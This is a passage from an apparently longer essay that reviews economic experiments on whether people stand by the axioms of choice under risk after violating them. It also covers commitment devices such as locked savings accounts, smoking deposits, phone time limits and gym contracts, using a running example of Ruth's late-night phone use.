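Some meta-preferences, such as Ruth's rule that long-term goals beat momentary pleasures, concern how a person's choices should fit together. Economists have studied such preferences using lotteries and much simpler rules, the choice axioms of decision theory. Lotteries make it easy to tell whether a choice breaks a rule, and experimenters can pay people according to what they choose. They can then observe what someone does when a rule she approves of conflicts with a choice she has just made.

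### Savage's second thoughts

In 1952, the economist Maurice Allais presented the statistician Leonard Savage with two hypothetical choices between gambles. In the version Savage later published, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the gambles pay as follows.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
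| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Savage preferred Gamble 1, which made him rich for certain, to Gamble 2. He also preferred Gamble 4, which offered a much larger prize at nearly the same odds, to Gamble 3. These choices violated his own theory, and he then convinced himself that he had made an error (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden 2020). Under his sure-thing principle, a person should ignore any ticket that pays the same whichever gamble she picks, which eliminates tickets 12 to 100 of the 100 tickets in both comparisons. On the other eleven tickets, Gambles 3 and 4 are identical to Gambles 1 and 2, so anyone who prefers 1 to 2 should prefer 3 to 4. Savage switched to Gamble 3. He wrote that preferences are subjective and can't be wrong in the ordinary way, but "in a different, more subtle sense they can be".

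Allais thought these choices needed no correction. Someone who takes Gamble 2 and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain fortune, while someone who takes Gamble 4 and draws the same ticket had only a small chance of winning. A person might reasonably care about that difference.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, call a violation of an axiom a mistake if the person would not maintain it once she understood what the axiom and her choices implied. If she would maintain it, the violation is intentional. Savage's first choices were a mistake by this definition, but a follower of Allais could pick the same two gambles intentionally, so we can't tell from the choices alone whether a violation is a mistake. Because the definition depends on the person's own judgment, it is close to the idea of a reflective preference.

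### Six axioms and a reason to break them

Nielsen and Rehbeck tested six axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | Whoever picks A over B and B over C must pick A over C | Someone who picks $5 over a mug, and the mug over a pen, picks $5 over the pen |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Removing an option that a person didn't pick should not change her pick | Someone who picks soup from soup, salad and pie still picks soup when the pie runs out |
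| First-order stochastic dominance | Pick the lottery with the better chance of reaching every amount | A 30% chance of $10 beats a 20% chance of $10 |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportions, should not change which is better | Someone who prefers $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000 also prefers a 25% chance of $3,000 to a 20% chance of $4,000 |
| Branch independence | If two lotteries share a part, replacing that part in both should not change which is better | Whether tickets 12 to 100 pay $500,000 or nothing should not have affected Savage's choice |
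| Consistency | Whoever picks A over B once picks it every time | Someone gives the same answer when the question comes up again |

In the independence example, the second pair of lotteries is the same as the first, except that every chance of winning is cut to a quarter of its original value. Many people nevertheless switch to the $4,000 lottery, a pattern known as the common-ratio effect. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, re-examined 143 versions of this test from 39 articles and found that the effect depends systematically on the design, including how far the experimenters cut the chances. The share of people who break an axiom in an experiment therefore partly reflects which lotteries the experimenters chose, which makes it a poor measure of how much people care about the axiom.

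People can also have a reason to break an axiom. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) show how a wish to avoid regret can lead people to violate transitivity. Suppose one draw from 100 numbered tickets decides three lotteries. The first pays €24 on tickets 1 to 40 and €5 on the rest. The second pays €14 on tickets 1 to 70 and €3 on the rest. The third pays €9 on every ticket. Someone who hates missing out may choose the second over the first, for fear of getting €5 when she could have had €14. She may choose the third over the second to avoid getting €3 instead of €9. But she may also choose the first over the third to avoid getting €9 instead of €24. Her choices form a cycle, although her reason is the same each time. In a 1991 experiment with lower stakes, 21 percent of 100 people made this cycle of choices.

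Regret can even make a plainly worse lottery attractive. In another of Herweg and colleagues' examples, both lotteries give a 20 percent chance of €30, but the better one adds a 42 percent chance of €9 and the worse one a 38 percent chance. Whenever the worse lottery pays €30, the better one pays nothing. In a 1992 experiment, again with lower stakes, 42 percent of 90 people chose the worse lottery. Economists disagree about whether it is rational to give up money to avoid regret, but someone who does so isn't necessarily confused about the odds.

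### Selecting rules, breaking them and reconsidering

Nielsen and Rehbeck's main experiment had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. In the first stage they considered eighteen rules, shown as diagrams with coloured circles standing for unspecified lotteries. Six rules were the axioms, six were their opposites, called control axioms, and six were meaningless rules that made it harder to notice that each axiom was paired with its opposite. The control for transitivity, for example, requires someone who picks A over B and B over C to pick C over A.

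Agreeing with a rule normally has no consequences, so the experimenters made it affect participants' pay. For each rule, a participant decided whether to have it applied on her behalf or to make the choice herself. If she selected transitivity and the experimenters later drew that decision for payment, she would choose between lotteries A and B and between B and C, and they would use the rule to choose between A and C for her. If she hadn't selected transitivity, she would make that last choice herself. She selected rules knowing only that the lotteries could pay anything from $0 to $30, so selecting one made sense if she expected to be happy with its results in nearly every case.

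Participants selected the axioms about 85 percent of the time and the control axioms about 10 percent, so they were not just saying yes to everything or trying to avoid the work of choosing. Declining an axiom is harder to interpret, because someone who agrees with it and expects to follow it anyway gains little by selecting it.

In the second stage, participants made 33 lottery choices that Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because similar ones had produced violations in earlier studies. People who had selected an axiom broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for people who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The choices were therefore almost useless for working out who endorsed the axioms, and finding out required asking people directly. Taking the figures at face value, someone who broke an axiom in a given choice had about an 87 percent chance of having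 selected it, compared with about 84 percent for someone who obeyed it.

In the third stage, participants saw each of their violations next to the rule they had selected, with a neutral explanation of the choice that following the rule would have led to. They could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. Any of these decisions could also count for payment, so a careless revision could cost them money.

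In 468 cases, participants made choices that violated an axiom they had selected. They changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom in 47 percent of these cases, dropped the axiom and kept their choices in 13 percent, and left the conflict as it was in 37 percent. Among people who resolved the conflict, 79 percent sided with the axiom, compared with only 36 percent for the control axioms.

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47 percent as mistakes, since participants had more information when they revised than when they first chose. The 37 percent are harder to interpret. A participant who keeps both the rule and the choice that breaks it may not have understood the conflict or may have been tired. The share of conflicts left unresolved rose from 31 percent at participants' first opportunity to 40 percent at their last. It rose from 33 to 65 percent in another version of the experiment, which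 charged participants $1 for making a choice themselves and so led them to select more rules. Some participants may also have liked the rule in general but wanted an exception. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite an argument by the economist Itzhak Gilboa and his co-authors that people sometimes side with a rule and sometimes with their judgement of a case, without having to abandon either.

Careful thinkers were not especially likely to change their choices to fit an axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran an online experiment on the independence axiom with 500 people, who also took a test of questions with tempting wrong answers. People with below-average scores changed their lotteries to fit the axiom in 36 percent of cases and dropped the axiom in 17 percent. For those with above-average scores, the figures were about equal, at 27 and 30 percent. This is only a correlation, and low scorers may have sensibly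 used the axiom to settle choices they found hard. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people who change their choices to fit an axiom have reflected more.

### Which axioms people defend

The overall figures combine very different axioms. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one axiom at a time in *Reconsidering mistakes*. The original analysis had treated every violation as a separate observation, which gave more weight to people with many violations and to axioms tested with many lotteries. Bayle and colleagues instead calculated, for each person and axiom, the share of violations that the person corrected by changing their lottery choices.

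They confirmed that people prefer the axioms to their opposites and that selecting an axiom doesn't make people more likely to obey it. But the tendency to revise in favour of an axiom more often than its opposite was statistically significant only for transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

| Axiom | Violations of the axiom that people corrected | Violations of its opposite that people corrected |
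|---|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 78% of 63 | 14% of 42 |
| Transitivity | 66% of 41 | 0% of 22 |
| Consistency | 79% of 52 | 43% of 7 |
| Branch independence | 55% of 22 | 25% of 8 |
| Independence | 34% of 96 | 24% of 29 |
| First-order stochastic dominance | 29% of 194 | 44% of 16 |

The null result for consistency may be due to a lack of data. Hardly anyone selected the opposite of consistency, so there are only seven violations of it to compare with, and people corrected the great majority of their violations of consistency. The null result for independence is more convincing. In the online experiment, which had far more cases, people corrected 31 percent of their violations of independence and the same share of their violations of its opposite.

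Bayle and colleagues suggest both that people reject independence and that it is too complicated for them to recognise when they have broken it. Only the first explanation implies that people don't want to follow the rule, because someone who can't see that she has broken a rule hasn't decided against it. In the laboratory, participants dropped independence in only 16 percent of cases and left the conflict between the rule and their choices unresolved in 47 percent, which looks more like confusion or fatigue than open rejection. The pattern was similar for dominance, the most popular axiom. Ninety percent of people selected it, but they corrected fewer than a third of their violations.

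The particular lotteries may matter as much as the axioms. Bayle and colleagues point out that in two of the three tests of transitivity, one option was clearly better on average and less risky. Anyone whose choices formed a cycle in those tests had probably made a mistake, and could easily see it afterwards. When lotteries are closer in value, the choice can depend more on taste.

Bayle and colleagues also ran a preregistered online replication with 451 Americans, publishing their analysis plan before they collected the data. The replication tested only one axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives. Seventy-eight percent of participants selected the axiom, and 51 percent selected its opposite. People who broke the axiom after selecting it corrected 21 percent of their violations on average, compared with 7 percent among people who broke the opposite rule after selecting it.

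This confirms that people treat the axiom differently from its opposite, but the results are much weaker than the original ones. At least 29 percent of participants must have selected both rules, even though the two always prescribe different choices. Some of these people were probably not paying attention. The laboratory participants corrected about 71 percent of their violations, but on the same measure the online participants left most of theirs uncorrected. The replication therefore supports the claim that some violations are mistakes, but not the stronger claim that most are.

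### Counting the people who never accepted the rule

Herweg and colleagues suspected that the original design had made the axioms look too attractive, since almost any rule seems sensible next to its absurd opposite. They dropped the control axioms and called the remaining ones "choice assistants" instead of rules. Participants could revise everything, including choices that already obeyed an axiom, and they saw all their choices relevant to an axiom together. For most participants, the display of each pair of lotteries also showed what one would pay when the other paid nothing, so they could see what they might regret.

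The main analysis covered 237 participants in Bonn and four axioms: dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a stronger form of consistency. The last requires people to treat two lotteries as the same if they give the same chances of the same prizes, even when different tickets win. On average, participants selected an axiom 61 percent of the time, much less often than in Ohio. As in Ohio, people who had selected an axiom broke it about as often as people who hadn't.

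Herweg and colleagues classified a violation as a mistake if the participant ended up selecting the axiom and obeying it, and as intentional if she ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. About a quarter of all cases involved a violation of one of these two kinds, and about 70 percent of those were intentional. Only about half of the participants had a clear pattern across all four axioms. Of these, 24 percent never broke an axiom, 24 percent made only mistakes, and 52 percent intentionally broke at least one axiom and made no clear mistakes. The last group was a little under a quarter of everyone in the analysis.

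It took more effort to be classed as having made a mistake than as having violated an axiom intentionally. A participant counted as having made a mistake only if she went back and changed her lottery choices. If she had never selected the axiom, broke it and then changed nothing, she counted as violating it intentionally, whether she had thought hard about it or just wanted to finish. In about 29 percent of the intentional cases, the participant had first selected the axiom and then dropped it, which is much better evidence that she rejected it. In the others, she may have had a considered objection, or she may have agreed with the axiom but preferred to choose for herself.

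Nielsen and Rehbeck looked at revisions only among people who had selected an axiom and then broken it. Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction to their own data.

| Axiom | Participants who selected it at first | Intentional share of clear violations, all participants | Intentional share, only those who selected it at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order stochastic dominance | 83% | 45% | 13% |
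| Transitivity | 68% | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 54% | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 40% | 91% | 63% |

The restriction lowered the intentional share by about 30 percentage points for every axiom, so much of the disagreement between the two experiments is about whom to count. People who declined an axiom at the start should be counted if we want to know how many people accept it, which is the question for a designer who wants to build the same rule into everybody's assistant. They are irrelevant if we want to know how well a person's endorsement of a rule survives a conflict with her own choices, because they had no endorsement to test. That is the question for an assistant that has already heard Ruth's rules.

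The choice of which participants to count doesn't explain the whole difference, because even with the restriction, dominance was the only rule whose violations were significantly more likely to be mistakes. Showing people what they might regret does not seem to explain the rest. Another 112 participants saw the lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's format, which hid the information about regret, and the intentional share was still 83 percent for transitivity, 71 percent for consistency and 87 percent for branch independence. Nobody in this group broke dominance, because the format made the better lottery obvious. Regret could justify the violations, but the experiment gives little evidence that it caused them. The remaining difference might come from the missing control axioms, the milder wording or the chance to review several choices at once, since someone who sees that she has broken a rule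 twice may conclude that she doesn't want the rule. Herweg and colleagues changed all these features together, so their results can't show which ones mattered.

### Arguments from both sides

In older experiments, researchers gave people arguments instead of asking them to select rules. In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon discussed participants' violations with them and let them change their minds, and many later researchers adopted this approach. In a more sceptical 1974 study, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people hypothetical choices like Savage's, then showed them written arguments for the opposite way of choosing. Few people changed their choices, and violations remained common.

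In 2024, Humphrey and Kruse repeated this experiment with 147 people at the University of Osnabrück, who played for real money. The 60 people who had broken the sure-thing principle read a version of Savage's argument for it, and 32 of them switched to obeying it. The 87 who had obeyed it read a version of Allais's argument against it, and 33 switched to breaking it. The total number obeying the principle therefore went from 87 to 86.

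If Humphrey and Kruse had shown an argument only to the people who broke the principle, more than half of them would have "corrected" their choices, and the principle would have looked like a rule that most people accept on reflection. Nielsen and Rehbeck's third stage has a similar limitation. Participants could drop an axiom, but they saw no argument for doing so, and those who had obeyed it were not prompted to reconsider.

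The arguments did have one systematic effect, on how people broke the sure-thing principle. A person can break it by choosing as Savage first did, or by doing the reverse and taking Gambles 2 and 3. Before the arguments, the two patterns were about equally common. Afterwards, 50 people chose as Savage first did and only 11 did the reverse, a pattern for which Humphrey and Kruse knew of no argument. People seem to have given up violations they couldn't defend and kept, or even adopted, ones they could. According to Bayle and colleagues, a second study by Humphrey and Kruse in 2025 also found that people continue to violate independence when they hear the case for it.

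### Reconsidering hypothetical retirements

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to imagine investing for retirement and presented the same choice in several forms, without using abstract rules or written arguments. One question might show an investment as a gamble whose prize was another gamble, and another might show only the overall chance of each income. If a student chose differently in the two, she saw both answers on one screen. The experimenters asked whether it made sense for her choices to differ or whether they should be the same, and she could then change either answer, both or neither.

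They also asked students to reconsider pairs of answers that already agreed. The 237 students who came back for a second session some weeks later revised only 1.9 percent of these pairs but made 46 percent of the conflicting pairs agree. So being asked to think again was not enough to make people change their answers. Over the two sessions, conflicts fell from 22.4 percent of the possible number to 8.4 percent, and circular choices fell from 38.1 percent to 5.3 percent.

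One kind of conflict did not decline. Some students made a different choice about a later investment when they had first turned down a safe option than when the safe option had never come up, a difference the theory treats as irrelevant. The rate of this conflict was 13.9 percent at the start and 14.2 percent at the end. As many students became more cautious after giving up the safe option as became bolder, which counts against the possibility, raised by Benjamin and colleagues, that giving it up made people more willing to take risks.

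Benjamin and colleagues assume that reconsidered choices are closer to what a person would prefer under ideal conditions, and they cite Railton and Lewis among philosophers who make such conditions central. The students' own explanations support this assumption only in part. When they revised a choice, they said 46 percent of the time that they had made a mistake, but 38 percent of the time they chose the explanation "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want". Benjamin and colleagues take this to mean that the students came to understand their preferences better, but it could also mean that the experiment gave them new ones. When students kept conflicting choices, their most common explanation, at 57 percent, was that the situations were different enough to justify choosing differently.

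Students' final choices in the two sessions matched 72.2 percent of the time, compared with 68.1 percent for their initial choices. This small improvement is some evidence that they were moving towards preferences they already had, because questions that merely pushed them to be consistent might have led them to different answers in each session. Many of the conflicts that students had removed in the first session were back at the start of the second, so the effect of a single round of reconsideration only partly lasted.

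### Approving of a rule before seeing what it costs

When someone endorses a rule in the abstract, she is in effect predicting that she will like its results in cases she hasn't considered. The Ohio participants approved of dominance when it was shown as a diagram of coloured circles, then broke it when they saw actual lotteries. Some then changed their lottery choices, and others gave up the rule. A person's endorsement is therefore much better evidence of what she wants on reflection if she keeps it after seeing a choice it would overturn than if she gives it beforehand. First choices aren't conclusive either, since people correct many of their violations, especially when the rule is simple.

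Someone could try a similar procedure with Ruth's rule that long-term goals beat momentary pleasures. She would first decide whether she wanted her phone to apply it. Then she would look at particular nights, including some when she followed the rule, and say whether she would change what she did or change the rule. She should also hear the best case for staying up. If she kept the rule on work nights and dropped it on Fridays, that would be more useful to know than her original endorsement. The rules people state first may not be the ones they would keep, which matters for any proposal that an assistant use people's own rules to combine their conflicting desires.

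The lottery experiments are less informative about what Ruth should do on a given night, because the axioms only require her choices to be consistent with one another. Someone who always prefers videos to sleep satisfies all of them, and so does someone who always prefers sleep. If Ruth plans at breakfast to sleep but chooses videos at one in the morning, her choices are inconsistent. She could fix this by going to bed or by giving up her breakfast plans, and consistency gives her no reason to favor either.

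Few people have strong feelings about branch independence before they take part in an experiment on it. They have held their rules about loyalty, health or religion for longer, and other people may approve or disapprove of those rules. They might defend them more stubbornly than they would an axiom, or be less willing to admit to an exception.

Lotteries also involve no craving. A participant who decides that she chose badly can resolve the conflict by clicking on the other lottery. But Ruth may know that another hour of videos breaks her rule and still watch them. To act on her second thoughts, she may have to restrict her later choices, for example by paying for an app that locks her phone at midnight.

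## Commitment experiments: when people pay to restrain themselves

If Ruth paid for an app that locked her phone at midnight, she would be acting on her stated wish to stop scrolling. Economists call such an app a commitment device, which people use to restrict or penalise their own later choices. Suchy and Toussaert (2024), in *How Robust is Commitment Demand?*, count more than 50 economic studies that measured what share of people accept one. The share ranged from 11 to 93 percent.

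### Why someone would want fewer options

Suppose Ruth decides at breakfast which options she will have at one in the morning. She can leave herself both the videos and sleep, or only sleep. On the usual economic view, the longer menu can't be worse, because she can still sleep if she wants to, and she can stay up if she has a good reason. So if she prefers the shorter menu, she probably expects either to choose from the longer one in a way she now disapproves of, or to find resisting the videos unpleasant.

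Her preference is about her own later conduct, which makes it close to a second-order volition. She doesn't have to want to lose the craving, and the lock wouldn't remove it.

Commitment devices make it harder to contrast what people say with what they do. Caplan discounted alcoholics' regret because expressing it helps them avoid blame. But when a drinker pays to have his drinking penalised, the payment is as much a part of his behaviour as the drinking. Someone who trusts only revealed preferences then finds two that conflict, and can't choose between them by trusting behaviour over words.

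Declining a device is weak evidence that a person is content. Ruth will buy the lock only if she expects to give in without it and thinks it will stop her without causing too much trouble on nights when she needs her phone. She might want to stop just as much but decline the lock because she wrongly expects to manage on her own. Buying the lock isn't conclusive either. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that an observer still has to assume something about why people buy locks.

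### Locked savings, forfeited deposits and paid sobriety

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, surveyed 1,777 current or former clients of a Philippine bank. A month later, they offered 710 of these clients, chosen at random, an account that blocked withdrawals until a date or balance the client had chosen. Of those, 202 (28.4 percent) accepted. Women who were more patient about distant trade-offs than about immediate ones were more likely to accept, which is consistent with wanting to protect their savings from their own later impatience. After a year, average balances had grown by 81 percentage points more among clients offered the account than in the control group.

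Some clients may have been protecting their money from other people. The project summary *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that married women with little bargaining power at home spent more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances when they were offered their own account. A woman who locks up money to keep it from her husband may not object to any of her own desires.

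In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers an account to deposit money in for six months, after which they would take a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed, and it went to charity if they failed. Eleven percent accepted. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group, and the effect persisted in surprise tests at twelve months. If the offer affected only the people who accepted it, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points. Karlan disclosed in the paper that he was president of stickK.com, which offers commitment contracts online, but results measured by urine test leave little room for biased interpretation.

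Far more smokers say in surveys that they regret starting than accepted the account. Some of that regret may be shallow, but even a smoker who badly wants to stop has a reason to refuse if he doubts that the deposit would change his behaviour, because he should then expect to lose it.

*Alcohol and Self-Control* (Schilbach 2019) reports a three-week experiment with 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in India. Most were willing to forgo a substantial amount of money to give themselves an incentive to stay sober. Drivers randomly assigned these incentives drank less during the day but no less overall, so they seem to have shifted their drinking to later hours. They didn't earn noticeably more, but their savings rose by 50 percent.

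The drivers' choices were evidence that they wanted to be sober during the day, which is narrower than wanting to drink less. An assistant that took those choices as a request for help with abstinence would go beyond what the drivers had paid for.

### Time limits on social media

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital Addiction* (2021) reports the experiment closest to Ruth's situation. In spring 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, who installed an app that recorded their screen time. The app also let a random 60 percent of them set daily time limits on other apps. Any change to a limit took effect the next day. Most people who reached a limit had to wait between two and twenty minutes to extend it, or couldn't extend it at all.

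Setting limits was optional and earned participants nothing. Even so, 89 percent set limits tight enough to reduce their usual use, and 78 percent still had such limits in the last three weeks of the study. Over twelve weeks, their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers was 22 minutes a day (16 percent) lower than the control group's. On average, they would give up \$4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks.

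If participants had kept to their limits, they would have cut their usual daily app use by about 53 minutes. They cut less than half of that, mainly because they gave themselves extra time. About half of the time they saved went to other apps, on which they were less likely to have set limits.

Allcott and colleagues also randomly assigned some participants to be paid \$2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, which suggests that social media use is habit-forming.

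The researchers combined the two treatments to estimate how much use is due to self-control problems. They define a self-control problem as using more than one would have chosen in advance. In simplified form, the calculation goes as follows:

1. A price of \$2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day. If the response is proportional, a reduction of one hour a day requires a price of about \$2.68.
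2. The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in their first three weeks. A price of $2.68 \times 24.3/60 \approx 1.09$ dollars an hour would have had the same effect. The model treats this as the strength of temptation, so that people in the moment act as if an hour were worth \$1.09 more than they thought beforehand.
3. Using the apps less also weakens the habit. From how slowly the effect of the payments faded, the researchers' estimates imply that each minute of lasting reduction eventually lowers demand by another 0.49 minutes. That further reduction weakens the habit again, and so on. The long-run total is

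$$24.3\,(1 + 0.49 + 0.49^2 + \cdots) = \frac{24.3}{1-0.49} \approx 48 \text{ minutes a day.}$$

4. Participants had been using these apps for 153 minutes a day, and 48 minutes is 31 percent of that.

Unlike the measured effect of 22 minutes, the 48-minute estimate depends on the model. If the model were right about habits, the effect of the limits should have grown over the weeks, but it shrank slightly. But the calculation also assumes that the limits removed all temptation, even though participants kept extending them, and dropping that assumption makes the estimate larger.

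People also differ widely around the average. In the policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. They add that short videos have become far more popular since 2020, so the figures may be out of date.

The surveys also walked participants through setting limits that matched their stated ideal. At the start of the study, only 5 percent of people used an app to limit their phone use. This suggests that many people want to limit their use and would do so if someone made it easy, but some participants may have set limits only because the survey encouraged them to.

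### Contracts to go to the gym less

In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2019), Carrera, Royer and colleagues tested whether accepting a commitment shows a wish to change. They offered 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest a choice between \$80 outright and \$80 only if they visited at least a set number of times in four weeks. The conditional offer could never pay more than the outright one, so choosing it looks like an attempt to make oneself exercise.

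| Visits required in four weeks | Members who chose the condition | Estimated average loss to those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 8 | 64% | \$7.91 |
| At least 12 | 49% | \$18.69 |
| At least 16 | 32% | \$10.51 |

The researchers also offered members \$80 on the condition that they visited *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 percent accepted. Nearly half of the members who accepted a contract to go more also accepted the contract to go less at the same threshold. Someone might have a reason to commit to at least 12 visits or to fewer than 12, but not to both.

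Inattention explains little of this, because only 1.8 percent of members chose \$0 over a chance of money when a question tested their attention. Carrera and colleagues suggest that people make large random errors in judging what a contract is worth to them, or feel some pressure to accept whatever challenge the experimenter proposes. Either would make people who accept one contract more likely to accept its opposite, which is what happened.

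The members did want to change, though. Carrera and colleagues measured this another way, by asking what members would pay for a bonus for each visit. Someone who expects to go eight times should value an extra dollar per visit at about \$8. If she would pay \$10, the other \$2 is what she would pay to change her own behaviour. This premium averaged \$2.01 for each dollar added to the bonus, or \$1.20 in a more cautious calculation that leaves out the first dollar, where pressure to accept might inflate the figure.

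Some members learned how often they had gone to the gym in the past, and that people there tend to overestimate their future visits. This raised the premium but made members 8 percentage points less likely to accept contracts to go more. A member whose premium was one standard deviation higher was only about 2 percentage points more likely to accept a contract. So the members as a group wanted to exercise more than they expected to, but an observer could infer almost nothing about how much a particular member wanted this from her accepting a contract.

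Random assignment to the twelve-visit contract increased attendance by 3.5 visits among members who had chosen it and by 4 among members who had turned it down. The fact that a commitment device works therefore doesn't prove that the people who accept it had a self-control problem.

Allcott and colleagues argue that this criticism applies less to their phone limits. Gym members accepted or declined an unfamiliar contract once, while phone users set their limits repeatedly over twelve weeks. People with tighter limits were also more likely to say they wanted to use their phones less. The repetition is the stronger point, because a commitment that someone renews after living with it is better evidence of what she wants than one she accepts beforehand. A user locked out on Monday night could have removed the limit from Tuesday onwards, but most people kept theirs, and only about 4 percent switched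 off the feature for good.

How researchers ask may also affect how many people seem to want commitment. In the studies that Suchy and Toussaert reviewed, take-up tended to be highest when people ranked their options, lower when they chose directly and lowest when they put a price on the device. The studies offered different devices to different people, so the comparison is only suggestive. Very few measured the same person's demand more than once. Suchy and Toussaert designed an experiment to do this, in which people at the University of Oxford compared seven versions of a food-ordering site with different ranges of meals. Each person expressed preferences by all three methods, twice. The experiment was complete by August 2025, but its registry entry still listed no results then.

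### Buying a commitment and then breaking it

More than a third of the gym members who chose and received the twelve-visit contract missed the target. Failure was even more common in *When Commitment Fails*, a field experiment by the economist Anett John. She offered low-income people in the Philippines an account in which they committed to regular deposits and chose their own penalty for missing them. Average savings rose substantially, but 55 percent of clients defaulted and lost money.

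John suggests that clients may have chosen penalties too weak to overcome their self-control problems, which can happen when people know they have a problem but underestimate it. Carrera and colleagues estimate that gym members expected to give later consequences 84 percent of their full weight when the time came to decide, but actually gave them only 55 percent.

Suppose the same figures hold for Ruth. An hour of videos tonight is worth 4 to her, and the tiredness will make her 4.5 worse off tomorrow. At breakfast both are in the future, so she gives both full weight and would rather sleep. She predicts that at one in the morning she will favour watching by $4 - 0.84 \times 4.5 = 0.22$. To prevent this, she agrees to pay a friend 0.5 on the spot if she watches. But that night she actually favours watching by $4 - 0.55 \times 4.5 \approx 1.5$, so she watches and pays. A penalty of 2 would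 have stopped her. By her valuation at breakfast, watching under the contract leaves her 1 worse off, compared with 0.5 if she had never made it.

Some people may also choose a contract knowing that they might break it. Detkova (2025), in *Essays in Experimental Economics*, gives the example of someone who promises to pay a friend \$10 if she misses a gym session. On an ordinary day the promise gets her to the gym, but if she is ill she pays the \$10 and stays at home. A promise of \$100 might make her go while ill, so the smaller penalty suits her better even though she will sometimes have to pay it.

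Detkova and Egor Stoyan tested this with 76 students, who returned to the laboratory a week later to copy out Greek letters for pay. Each student would get either short or long tasks, by chance. They could commit in advance to completing a minimum number and choose the penalty for falling short. Some contracts applied only if the tasks were long, while others applied either way. A student might think they needed a certain penalty to complete a given number of long tasks, but set a lower one for at least that many tasks in a contract that applied either way. Detkova counts such a student as prepared to break that contract if the tasks were long. By this measure, students planned for possible failure in 30 to 40 percent of contracts.

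These contracts were more common when the tasks were more burdensome, as the theory of planned failure predicts. Students may still have produced some of them by setting penalties carelessly, since the gym experiment shows that people can be careless about commitments. A broken commitment may therefore mean that the person underestimated her temptation, or that something came up that she had deliberately left room for. To tell which, an observer could ask what she expected when she made the commitment.

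People may also make the opposite error and pay for restrictions they turn out not to need, a possibility Ek and Samahita (2023) explore in *Too much commitment?* If they do, paying for a lock would show that Ruth worried about giving in, but not that she would have given in.

### The planner and the person in the moment

Suppose Ruth buys a lock that cannot fail. At one in the morning she wants to watch the videos and can't, because of a decision she made at breakfast. Economists who study commitment usually side with her earlier preference. For example, Carrera and colleagues calculated gym members' losses using people's long-run preferences as the standard, an approach the researchers describe as "common but not uncontroversial".

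There are good reasons to side with the planner. At breakfast, Ruth can weigh the late night against the tired morning when neither is immediate. She will probably hold the same view the following afternoon, whereas her preference for the videos may last an hour. At one in the morning, she gets the pleasure now and the tiredness later, so it is hard for her to be impartial.

But none of these advantages comes from being earlier. Parfit imagined a nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who expects to inherit vast estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that transfers the land and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks. In middle age, he asks. He may hold this later view calmly for the rest of his life, so it isn't a passing craving. Anyone who thinks his wife should keep her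 promise probably thinks so because his earlier ideals were better, or because promises are binding. Someone who sided with an earlier self simply because it came first would also have to side with a young miser who bound himself never to give anything away.

People often know more in the moment than they did when they committed themselves. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed a woman who asks her obstetrician before the birth to withhold anaesthesia even if she begs for it during labour. When she does beg, pain may be distorting her judgement, but she also knows how bad the pain is, which she could only guess when she made the request. Similarly, Ruth knows at one in the morning what sort of day she has had. If she has just learned that a friend is ill, watching something silly for an hour may be a sensible response that she couldn't have planned for at breakfast.

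She is also the one who has to resist. When she plans an early night, she may picture herself asleep and forget the hour she would spend lying there wanting her phone. Bruckner points out that she can't change tonight's preference merely by putting the phone away, and the same is true of using a lock.

Allcott and colleagues also tested whether participants' lives went better when they used their phones less. Participants in both treatments reported fewer signs of phone addiction, such as losing sleep or using their phones longer than they intended. Those who received the payments also reported slightly higher well-being overall, mostly because they could concentrate better. But neither treatment had a clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The reductions lasted only weeks, so this is weak evidence about the effects of lifelong habits. The results do suggest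 that, for the average participant, less was at stake than the word "addiction" implies.

### Is there an inner rational self?

Some economists doubt that people have a hidden preference for either self to represent. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in a 2016 paper that behavioural economists tend to picture a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. The agent has consistent preferences, but the shell causes mistakes in acting on them. Economists then try to help the person by working out what the inner agent wants.

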